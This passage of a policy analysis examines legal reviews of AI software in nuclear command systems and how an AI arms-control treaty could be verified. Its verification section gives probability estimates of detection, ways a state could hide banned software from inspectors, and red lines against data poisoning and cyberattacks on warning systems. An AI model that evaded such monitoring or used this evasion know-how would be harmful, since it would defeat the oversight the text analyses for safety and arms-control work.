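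Britain and France have two ways to avoid applying Article 36 to AI in NC3. They can say that a warning filter isn't a weapon and needs no review. If someone replies that the filter is part of a nuclear weapon system, they can say that Article 36 was largely a new rule in 1977 and that the Protocol's new rules don't cover nuclear weapons. China, North Korea and Russia have the wider obligation on paper, though outsiders know much less about what they do.

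Buchan finds another source for the duty in the Geneva Conventions, which all nine states have joined. The conventions require states to respect humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, and to ensure that others respect it. Buchan reasons that a state can't do this without checking a weapon before its forces use it. This reading is sensible, but the duty it creates is narrower than Article 36, because it begins only before deployment and covers only humanitarian law. States could also reject this reading. The United States has said that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, and Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, describe that position as the prevailing view. A treaty that only referred to existing review duties would therefore mean something different for almost every party.

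### Whether the software is a weapon, means or method

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare. Buchan describes a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, and includes any sensor or software that is an "integral element" of it. On this view, Israel's Iron Dome air defence is a single weapon system because it runs as one continuous process from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use either, such as bombing from high altitude.

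Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 reviews must cover decision-support software. Buchan counts Gospel, the Israeli program that proposes buildings as targets, as a means of warfare even though officers make the final choice. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. Reinhold and colleagues report that some lawyers would review decision support if it is integral to military decisions and makes humanitarian law harder to apply. Others think Article 36 covers it only if a state has chosen to extend its reviews to include it.

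| System | Integral element of a weapon? | Direct effect on the ability to attack? | Integral to decisions, and makes the law harder to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-execution software | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it removes a chance to refuse |
| Targeting planner | Doubtful: it works apart from the missile | Yes, like Gospel | Yes |
| Warning classifier | No, unless it is linked to launch | Depends on the state's launch posture | Probably |
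| Briefing tool | No | Doubtful | Probably |

Launch-execution software is the easiest case, since the missile can't fire without it, but a government could still find a definition that excludes it. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited its definition of weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and its definition of weapons to chemical and conventional arms. An official who followed that wording would not have reviewed the launch software or the warhead.

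A targeting planner counts as a means of warfare under Buchan's test. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers could treat the planner as an office tool.

Whether the warning classifier requires legal review depends on a state's doctrine. If leaders would wait until warheads landed before retaliating, the classifier helps people take shelter and has little effect on the ability to attack. In a state that might launch on warning, the same program could determine whether silo-based missiles launch before an enemy destroys them. Two countries could therefore run identical software but have different legal duties, and a country might acquire the duty as soon as it changed its doctrine.

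Only the test based on military decisions clearly covers the briefing tool, which is furthest from the missile but closest to the person who can order its launch.

This gap is serious because military AI is now deployed mainly in planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026). Treaty drafters could require a legal review of every trained model in the functions the treaty covers, without settling what a "means of warfare" is, and add that the review doesn't imply that the model is a weapon.

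### The law a reviewer would apply

Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, finds no treaty that mentions NC3 and no rule on how a state should organise it. Her code is non-binding, but its first part restates law that already governs the use of nuclear weapons, so a reviewer could start there.

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of repelling it. A warning classifier is therefore legally important whether or not it is a weapon. If it reports missiles that don't exist, there has been no armed attack and a retaliatory strike would be unlawful, though some lawyers would excuse a leader who made a reasonable mistake.

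Humanitarian law then limits how a state may fight, even in self-defence. Its main rules would give a reviewer specific things to check in a targeting planner:

- **Distinction.** Forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The reviewer would check how the software classifies a power station that supplies both a base and a city, and whether it recognises hospitals, dams and cultural sites.
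- **Proportionality in attack.** Forces may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. This is separate from proportionality in self-defence. The reviewer would check what the casualty estimate includes. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how American planners for decades calculated the damage from nuclear blast and left out fire. A model trained on such calculations would repeat the omission.
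- **Precautions.** Planners have to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. For a missile strike, all of this has to happen before launch.

The law on precautions is also relevant to the briefing tool. France declared that the duty to cancel an attack depends on the information available to the person deciding, and Canada and Germany have made similar statements about commanders. A leader could therefore act lawfully on a badly misleading briefing, even if the tool had left out the radars' failure to confirm an attack. The mistake would have been to install the tool without checking for such omissions, and a legal review is a good time to check for them.

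The law of neutrality and international criminal law also apply. States have to respect the territory of neutral countries, so fallout that crosses a border is a legal question for planners as well as a physical one. Under international criminal law, commanders can be responsible for unlawful orders and for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent, and subordinates have to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Crawford would put trained legal advisers at every stage of a launch decision. A leader with eight minutes to respond to a warning has little time for legal advice, so the advisers would have to do most of their work when planners prepare the options.

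Whether a state can ever use nuclear weapons lawfully is still disputed. In a 1996 advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that any use must comply with humanitarian law. It also held, by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of war, but that it couldn't conclude whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Crawford takes this to mean that there is probably no customary ban in such a case. That goes further than the court, which did not decide either way.

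The court also declined to decide whether the Protocol applies to nuclear weapons, but it held that states still have to follow rules in the Protocol that were already customary law. The British and French statements therefore don't free either country from the rule of distinction. The United States accepts this in practice, and its 2013 guidance on using nuclear weapons requires war plans to apply distinction and proportionality.

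Crawford lists the rule against leaving launch decisions to AI among the good practices in the second part of her code, not with existing law in the first. A reviewer today therefore couldn't reject a launch system just because it was automated. They would have to show that it could not make the judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. That argument would be strong, but a government could dispute it. A treaty with red lines would make the review much simpler, because reviewers apply all the international law that binds their state, which would then include the red lines.

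### When an approved system changes

A reviewer of an artillery shell can assume that next year's shells will behave like the ones in the test. Trained models are harder to review, and Buchan gives four reasons:

- Developers can't always explain a model's results, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".
- The training data may be incomplete or artificial, as they must be for a nuclear attack.
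- Some systems go on learning and develop new behaviour.
- An enemy can deceive a model, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

Buchan would require the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer should impose strict conditions or refuse approval. This would exclude many of today's most capable models from unsupervised roles in NC3, which is probably the right result.

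Reinhold and colleagues discuss continuous monitoring and periodic reviews for systems that learn in use. They also see a case for banning such learning in weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In NC3, the simplest rule would be to freeze every model before it enters service and treat each later version as new. A frozen model would slowly become outdated as other countries built new missiles, so updates would still be necessary.

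Lawyers disagree about which updates need another legal review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as letting defensive cyber software attack an enemy's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, and *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) calls for regular retesting and reapproval of military AI. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time.

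The material-change test works well for the drone because engineers know what a lighter body does, but they often can't predict what retraining will do to a model until they test it. Suppose an old and a new warning model each miss two launches in a thousand simulations. The old model missed two launches hidden by decoys, while the new one missed two from submarines near the coast, which would leave the leader the least time to decide. The new model is more dangerous, but nobody would know this from comparing the totals.

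A workable rule would separate testing from legal review. Engineers would repeat the full set of tests after every update. The lawyers would return to the system if any of the following happened:

- It gained a new function or a new group of users.
- The tests revealed a different kind of error, even if the overall score was the same or better.
- Fewer people checked its output, or they had less time to do so.
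- It contributed to a false alarm or another incident.
- The state accepted a new legal obligation.
- Two years had passed since the last review.

Calderia would have needed two new reviews under this rule, one for its new radar model and one for halving the number of officers who confirm each warning. The staffing cut didn't change any code, but Lawand stresses that reviewers can't judge a weapon separately from how forces expect to use it.

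Urgent repairs would need an exception. If engineers discover during a crisis that an enemy can blind the model, they can't wait weeks for a legal review. The treaty could let them install the repair at once, as long as a person can still see the unprocessed sensor data and the review follows within thirty days.

### Who could review independently

Most of the review bodies in Lawand's guide belong to defence ministries. This gives them access to secrets and experts, but their members may hesitate to reject a programme that their superiors have spent years defending. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a quick one. Lawand asks only that the body be able to work impartially, wherever it is located. Sweden went further than most by having the government appoint a delegation that included people from outside the ministry.

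A treaty could choose among three designs:

| Design | Access | Impartiality | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national office | Full, if the law guarantees it | Independent of the ministry but not of the state | Strong |
| Domestic panel with security clearances | Full, but usually for one review | Depends on who appoints the members | Good, though more people learn the secrets |
| International panel that reads a summary | Only what the state writes down | Best, in the eyes of other states | Good, if the summary is careful |

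A separate national office would be the best design for finding problems. It could employ its own engineers, keep records of earlier versions and return after every important update. In 1988 the US Congress created a similar body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee safety at the country's nuclear weapons plants. The board sits outside the Energy Department, which runs the plants. It can publish recommendations, and the energy secretary has to answer them. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access, and Congress strengthened the board's rights the following year. An office for NC3 would face the same pressure, and the far greater secrecy around NC3 would make restrictions easier to justify. The office would not be independent in practice in a country where no court or parliament can defy the leadership.

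A cleared panel is easier to set up, and respected outsiders can say things that officials can't. One such panel, the Kirkpatrick commission of 1992, reviewed nuclear safeguards in general. But a panel that disbands after its report can't review the model's replacement. Few people have the necessary clearances and know both AI and the law of war, and many who do have worked for the military or its contractors.

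Rivals would find an international panel the most credible, but it would know the least. One precedent is the Protocol's fifteen-member fact-finding commission, which can investigate alleged serious violations. States have to accept its authority separately from joining the Protocol. Britain did so in 1999 (UK Parliament, 1999) and has been the only nuclear-armed state to accept it since Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The other eight are unlikely to give more power to a panel that reviews their command systems. A panel that only reads summaries would need much less power, but it couldn't check whether the summaries are true.

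The best arrangement would probably combine a national office with an international panel. The office would examine the system and write a summary listing the function reviewed, the legal questions asked, the conditions imposed, any dissent and the date of the next review. The summary would leave out sensor performance, targets and response times. The panel could then ask why, for example, a state had reviewed its planning software for distinction but never considered neutral countries. Governments unwilling to accept this arrangement could start with France's 2020 suggestion that states exchange information on their review procedures and agree on best practices.

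Independence also depends on what happens after the review office refuses to approve a system. The ICRC expects states to act on a reviewer's finding by approving, stopping, modifying or restricting the weapon. A general staff would resist giving lawyers a final veto over a system it considered essential to deterrence. A reasonable compromise would let only the head of government overrule the office, in writing, with a copy sent to a legislative committee with the right clearances. The head of government would have some reason to be careful, knowing that a successor might read the document.

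### Approving software without approving nuclear war

A legal review of a radar filter doesn't settle whether anyone may lawfully use nuclear weapons. That depends on the target, the size of the warhead, the weather, who lives nearby and why the state is fighting. The International Court of Justice couldn't settle the question for every case, and a reviewer in a defence ministry can't either. Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have accepted that any use by them would be illegal, and many would find it absurd to certify a targeting planner as lawful. They might also fear that the certificate would make nuclear war look respectable.

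A legal review cannot rule on every possible attack, and Article 36 has never required it to. Commanders usually judge proportionality when they plan an attack, because they know the circumstances then. The reviewer asks whether the weapon would make that judgement harder, and sets conditions if it would. A reviewer can do the same for NC3 software by checking whether an officer can see contrary evidence, whether the planner flags protected sites, and whether someone can stop an order before launch.

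The reviewer can also test accountability. Mishra and colleagues worry that AI puts a "moral buffer" between people and the results of their decisions. A review could require each system to record what it showed, to whom and when, and could require a named officer to answer for each approval. These records would be much more useful after a false alarm than after a nuclear war, which might leave no court to read them. Investigators of a false alarm would need to know why an officer believed the system's output.

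The warning classifier is the system for which a legal review has the broadest justification, even though Article 36 may not cover it. An error in the classifier might cause a nuclear strike in reply to an attack that never happened. Governments that defend nuclear deterrence and governments that want to abolish it can agree that such a strike should never take place, so they could also agree to review the software that might cause it. Critics could still say that precautions mean little for a weapon that may kill a hundred thousand people even when everyone follows the rules. That is largely true of a strike on a city, which would be unlawful however good the software was, but the criticism has much less force for a strike launched in reply to a false warning.

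A treaty could give reviewers this question: "Would the expected use of this system make it harder for the people responsible to establish the facts, apply the law or refuse an unlawful order?" Each approval could then state that it covers only the software, not whether any use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. Nuclear-armed states and states that reject nuclear weapons could both accept that statement because neither would be conceding anything about the weapons.

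## Verifying compliance and responding to breaches

A national office might approve a warning model and engineers could install a different one a week later, so other states would want evidence of which model was running. The United States and Russia checked each other's missiles for decades but have almost no experience checking each other's software.

### How states verified limits on missiles

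The Soviet Union long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The superpowers therefore used satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies to check each other's compliance with the first missile limits they agreed in the early 1970s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). This worked because missile silos take a long time to build, stay in one place and have hardly any other use, so anyone with a good satellite photograph could count them.

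Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so later treaties needed inspectors on the ground. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the readings differed without revealing how either warhead worked. Under START I, the next major treaty, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They also kept a permanent watch at certain missile factories.

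New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to reduce their forces to its limits, as Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) records. Besides exchanging data, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and together they made 328. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts opened its nose, with the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors then counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number declared.

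Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for bilateral limits, non-proliferation or test bans. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the nuclear sites it had declared, and they missed secret ones before 1991. (A record of no known failures also leaves out any cheating that nobody has discovered.)

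### Why software is harder to check

The Future of Life Institute points out that algorithms can't be seen from outside, and BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* adds that an update can change how a command system works without visibly changing its hardware. Satellite images of a silo, for example, can't show whether a person or a program chose the missile's target.

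States can also copy and replace software in minutes. Under the 1987 treaty, Soviet crews blew up or crushed missiles while American inspectors watched, and rebuilding them would have required a factory. A state could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors who find only approved software therefore learn little beyond what was installed on the day of their visit.

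Much of the software serves several purposes. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares missile silos with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A model that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs is more like a fermenter, because an army can use it to plan a conventional strike, a nuclear strike or an arms control inspection. The Arms Control Association warns that once a state merges its nuclear and conventional command systems, a misconfigured program meant for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use. Inspectors would then have a reason to examine conventional software too, and states would welcome their visits even less.

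The hardest obstacle to verification is that secrecy protects deterrence. An inspector who learns how a warning model discards false tracks may have learned how to hide a real missile from it, whereas knowing that a missile carries four warheads doesn't show an inspector how to stop it. Daley describes a loop that makes this worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

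### Eighteen visits to a hundred sites

A simple calculation shows how much verification depends on recognising a violation. Suppose a state has 100 command and warning sites, and 5 of them run banned software. Inspectors choose 18 sites at random in a year, as many visits as New START allowed. The chance that they visit at least one of the five is:

1 − (82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96) ≈ 0.64

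Each fraction is the chance that another of the five sites is not visited. In general, for N sites, v violators and n visits, the chance of visiting at least one violator is 1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

A 64% chance of being caught each year would worry most governments, but it assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation. Suppose they recognise banned software only one time in ten. The formula becomes:

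Chance of detection = 1 − Σ P(k) × (1 − r)^k

Here r is the chance of recognising a violation on one visit, and P(k) is the chance that exactly k of the 18 visits are to violating sites. There is a 36% chance of visiting none of them, 42% of visiting one, 18% of visiting two and 4% of visiting more. If r is 0.1, the chance of detection is about 9%, and inspectors would need about eleven years of visits to get back to 64%.

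The host can lower the chance of detection further by replacing the software after a visit. If a site runs the approved version for nine weeks out of ten and the banned one in the tenth, inspectors visiting on a random day will detect the violation only one time in a hundred. The chance of detection over the year falls to 0.9%. A host that waited until the inspectors had used all 18 visits would run no risk until the next year. The inspectors could prevent that by saving a few visits, but they would still miss most of the banned software that was installed only temporarily.

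If inspectors also suspected 5% of the clean sites they visited, they would make nearly one false accusation a year but a correct one only about once in eleven years.

Visiting more sites would help less than improving inspectors' ability to recognise banned software. If inspectors visited all 100 sites but recognised banned software only one time in ten, the chance of detection would be 41%. If they visited only 18 sites but recognised it half the time, the chance would be 38%. Drafters should therefore look for rules whose violation an inspector could recognise, even if those rules aren't the ones they most want.

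### Whether inspection would be useless

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), Lin argues that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Past treaties limited weapons that were visible to satellites, but AI developers work indoors, and most are civilians. Inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code that runs on it, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and would require states to give up useful capabilities, so states shouldn't rely on them.

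The premise about code is the strongest, and for trained models it may even be too optimistic, since inspectors could read every number in a model without learning what it would do. Fujimoto and Benz say no method exists to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside such models, but their results aren't yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept, so inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detector.

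Past arms control treaties relied partly on satellites, but inspectors also counted warheads that satellites could not see. Those warheads were still physical objects, so the inspections offer little help in verifying limits on AI software.

Parts of a treaty could be verified even if inspectors can't verify code, because the treaty could also regulate cables, staffing or alert levels. For example, inspectors could check whether a cable connects two rooms without reading any code.

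Lin also treats verification as something a treaty either has or lacks, whereas governments have usually argued over how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. American opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult, and people disagreed about how much it mattered. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Drafters of an AI treaty could also leave out whatever they can't check, but states might then keep doing it, as both countries kept testing underground for decades.

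Whether the claim about lost capabilities holds depends on what the rule restricts. Lin mainly discusses AI that would help an adversary destroy a state's nuclear forces in a first strike, where secret cheating could bring a large advantage. For risks that a state's own AI poses to itself, he recommends self-restraint. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never delegate the launch decision to AI anyway. If so, they would have little reason to cheat on a ban on delegating it. Lin's argument is convincing against limits on software that tracks and targets an enemy's forces, but much less so against rules about a state's own safeguards. Those rules would still be harder to verify than New START's limits.

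### Checking people, cables and records

Inspectors could watch procedures instead of reading code. Lin considers AI less risky if the rest of the system can operate without it, and a host country could demonstrate that it can by switching off the AI and having a crew handle a simulated alarm. The drill would show that the crew can manage without the model, but not that they would question it in a crisis. The host could also show that launching a missile takes two people, because the switches are too far apart for one person to reach. That is good evidence about the launch console, but engineers could have built a bypass elsewhere.

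Physical separation is probably the best thing to inspect. If a treaty required an air gap between launch command and warning systems, inspectors could trace the cables leaving the launch equipment. They would need managed access, an arrangement from the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets the host cover sensitive equipment and turn off computers but requires it to answer the inspectors' question another way. Inspectors could still miss a hidden radio link, but adding one takes equipment and workers, and it's harder to remove before a visit than software is.

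Daley wants verification to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. Inspectors checking for an air gap, for example, could take away only a signed yes or no. They would still remember what they saw, and Daley accepts that some information will always leak.

Cryptographic records could show whether software has changed without revealing what it does. They use a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. The method would have three steps:

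1. A state's review office approves a model and gives the other parties its hash.
2. The computers in the warning centre start only software whose hash is on the approved list, and record every change.
3. During a visit, inspectors have the computer calculate the hash of the software it is running, and compare the two.

A matching hash shows only that the software is the version the state registered, and that version could still break the treaty. A rigged computer could also report the correct hash while running something else, so inspectors would need hardware that both sides trust, and none is ready for this use. A rival could also learn from the record of changes how often the state updates its model, which might be sensitive.

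Hashes would have a more modest use even without inspections. A state could deposit a hash of each new software version while keeping the software secret. After a serious false alarm, it could show the software to investigators, who could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since the deposit. Deposits would also make it harder to update software without telling anyone, a practice that participants in Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) suggested restricting. The 20 specialists there also discussed stronger authentication of orders and physical "interlocks" that block certain actions.

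People have exposed some of the most serious violations of past treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If forty people know and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33%, compared with the inspectors' 9%. If only five know, it is 5%. These numbers are invented. A person who revealed such a secret could face decades in prison or worse, but a treaty could at least require states to let staff report violations to a national review office without punishment.

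Intelligence agencies can find violations without anyone's permission, but a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source. Hacking into a rival's command network to check compliance could look like preparation for an attack and might break the treaty's ban on cyberattacks.

### Methods built for data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the large data centres where companies train and run their most advanced models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, but a warning filter might run on a single computer. According to the paper, these methods don't necessarily work for small or narrow models, and small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

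| Method | In a data centre | In nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Partly useful: ordinary processors can also reject unapproved software, but a rival has to trust them |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips | Very unlikely: a state would have to let a rival help design a listening device for its warning network |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Not useful: a small model disappears in the margin of error |
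| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Useful, but few people may know |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose a violation | Partly useful: the host would forbid many questions |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | Useful, but easy to mistake for preparation for an attack |

The methods based on people carry over best, but Baker and colleagues think they are unlikely to be reliable for small-scale uses, because those need so few people. Even for data centres, nobody has built or thoroughly tested many of the technical methods.

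Several other proposals also rely on AI computing being large in scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would move AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres. Neither method would detect a filter running on an old server in a bunker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, hope that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That may be realistic for a commercial data centre, but a nuclear command would be less willing to grant physical access than any other concession.

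Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring how much computing power states use for military AI. They think computing power may track risk more closely in military systems than elsewhere, and want researchers to test this. That link seems doubtful for nuclear warning systems, where the danger depends mostly on what the model is connected to and how much the crew trusts it.

### Which red lines states could check

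The table ranks the main proposed red lines from easiest to hardest to check. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily change places.

| Red line | What others could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate launch command | Cables and equipment, under managed access | A hidden link |
| No automated launch | Launch consoles that need two people; drills | A bypass elsewhere in the system |
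| No warning that rests on AI alone | That the state has two kinds of sensor; what a crew sees in a drill | Whether crews use both in a crisis |
| No cyberattack | Intrusions that the victim finds in its own network | Undetected intrusions; who was responsible |
| No data poisoning | Tampering that the victim finds in its own data | False material that looks genuine |
| Firebreaks | A demonstration on a stand-in system | Whether the real system has one |
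| Moratorium on high-risk models | Whether registered software has changed | An unregistered model on another computer |
| No AI targeting | Very little without a whistleblower | A planner who consults a model and types in the answer |
| No pre-emptive strike triggered by prediction | Almost nothing beforehand | Why a leader gave the order |

The bans on interference are unusual because the victim checks compliance. A state needs no permission to search its own network for intruders, and it will do so with or without a treaty, but it may struggle to show who was responsible for an intrusion.

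Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems as a further red line. The ban might have to cover drones and other vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise declare them all conventional. Russia's Poseidon, a large nuclear-armed underwater drone, is the best-known candidate for the ban. Inspectors could count such vehicles in port and perhaps check them for nuclear warheads with a radiation detector. But they couldn't tell from the hull how much a vehicle could do without orders.

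### Limits on alert levels

States could also limit how quickly they can launch instead of restricting the software. Kimball recommends moving away from postures that depend on prompt launch. De-alerting means making physical changes that delay a launch, such as storing warheads away from their missiles or blocking silo doors with heavy objects. If a missile takes six hours to prepare, a false warning from an AI system can't cause its launch within ten minutes. This is true for any software, including programs inspectors don't know about.

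Some steps that take nuclear weapons off alert are visible. Satellites can show whether bombers are sitting beside a runway with crews nearby, and could probably show a crane removing a heavy cover from a silo. Inspectors could check at a base that warheads were in storage. In 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were due for retirement. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon did the same with 503 missiles.

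De-alerting has serious drawbacks. In a crisis, a state that started putting its warheads back could appear to be preparing an attack, and its rival might hurry to do the same. A missile without its warhead is also useless if the enemy strikes first. Submarines at sea can hide from attackers, but that also means nobody could confirm they were off alert. States with secure submarines could more easily accept a delay in launching their silo-based missiles than states that depend on land-based missiles.

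Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on AI capabilities and suggest regulating behaviour instead. They point to a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. If a destroyer came too close, the other ship's crew could see it. A similar rule could keep AI-guided underwater drones a certain distance from the ports that missile submarines use. The country that owns the submarines could watch for violations without inspecting anyone's software.

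### Handling a suspected breach

New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials discussed questions about compliance. It decided by consensus and worked confidentially, so officials could discuss a problem without starting a public quarrel. Wasil and colleagues report that diplomats and a similar commission resolved the disputes that arose under START I. New START's commission had less success with Russia's complaint, repeated for years, that it couldn't confirm that the United States had made certain bombers and submarine launch tubes unable to use nuclear weapons. The two countries would probably find it even harder to settle a similar dispute about software.

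The commission last met in October 2021. Russia barred inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both countries said they would still keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other on site.

A consensus body can't do much when one party stays away. An AI treaty could require parties to meet within ten days of a request and make a missed meeting a breach in itself. This wouldn't force anyone to attend, but the other parties could respond to the absence without first proving anything about secret software.

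The treaty could then set out a sequence for handling a complaint:

1. The accuser asks a specific question. If it concerns a warning or a change in alert level, the other party answers through a hotline as soon as possible, and otherwise within thirty days.
2. The accused party offers evidence, such as a drill, a hash record or managed access to one site.
3. A joint technical panel reports how likely a breach is, including any dissent.
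4. If the party doesn't correct the problem by an agreed date, the others may respond.

When one party breaches an arms control treaty, the injured party usually responds by suspending its own compliance, but for some of these rules that would make no sense. If Russia automated a launch decision, the United States would gain nothing by automating its own, and everyone would be in more danger. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already bars states from answering a breach by suspending the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. An AI treaty could likewise keep the ban on automated launch and the duty to report false alarms in force whatever another party does. The injured party could instead suspend technical visits, withhold detailed reports or impose sanctions. Daley, writing about AI training, suggests graduated consequences that start with closer inspection and could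 include loss of market access.

### Changing the treaty or leaving it

Software will change faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, so an AI treaty could put its red lines in the articles and its reporting forms, test methods and list of covered functions in a protocol that is easier to change. New START had sixteen articles and a separate protocol, according to the US Department of Defense. Amendments to the articles needed ratification in both countries. The treaty's commission could agree changes to the protocol by itself if they didn't affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations, under the text in NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026). The treaty adapted reasonably well to new weapons, and in 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle.

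New START had much the same withdrawal clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice. A state could change its software substantially in that time, so an AI treaty should state clearly that all its rules still bind a departing state until the notice expires. The Geneva Conventions go further, because a state that denounces them during a war remains bound until the war is over. Nuclear-armed states might resist such a clause, but it would be especially dangerous for a government to announce during a crisis that a machine may soon control its missiles.

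New START expired in February 2026 because its ten-year term could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the parties had used that extension in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) still said they regretted that nobody had taken up the offer (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's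 Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

An AI treaty could avoid this by having no end date, with a review every few years. Governments could still leave, but they would have to decide to do so.

### Whether an unverified treaty is worth having

The United States and Russia have already made an unverified agreement about nuclear software. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, which meant changing the target data in the missiles' computers. Neither side could check that the other had made the change, and either could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement required almost nothing of either side and did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, but it might have been extremely valuable if someone had launched a missile by accident.

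The 2002 Moscow Treaty was binding but had almost no verification of its own. Its text, in Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2002), limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012 and set up a commission to meet twice a year, but it included no inspections. Inspectors under START I, which was in force until 2009, supplied much of the missing information, but an AI treaty would have no companion treaty with inspections to draw on.

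The strongest evidence against unverified treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the convention, and that an international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. The Pugwash workshop's report, by contrast, says that the difficulty of verification shouldn't prevent early agreement on core norms, including that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

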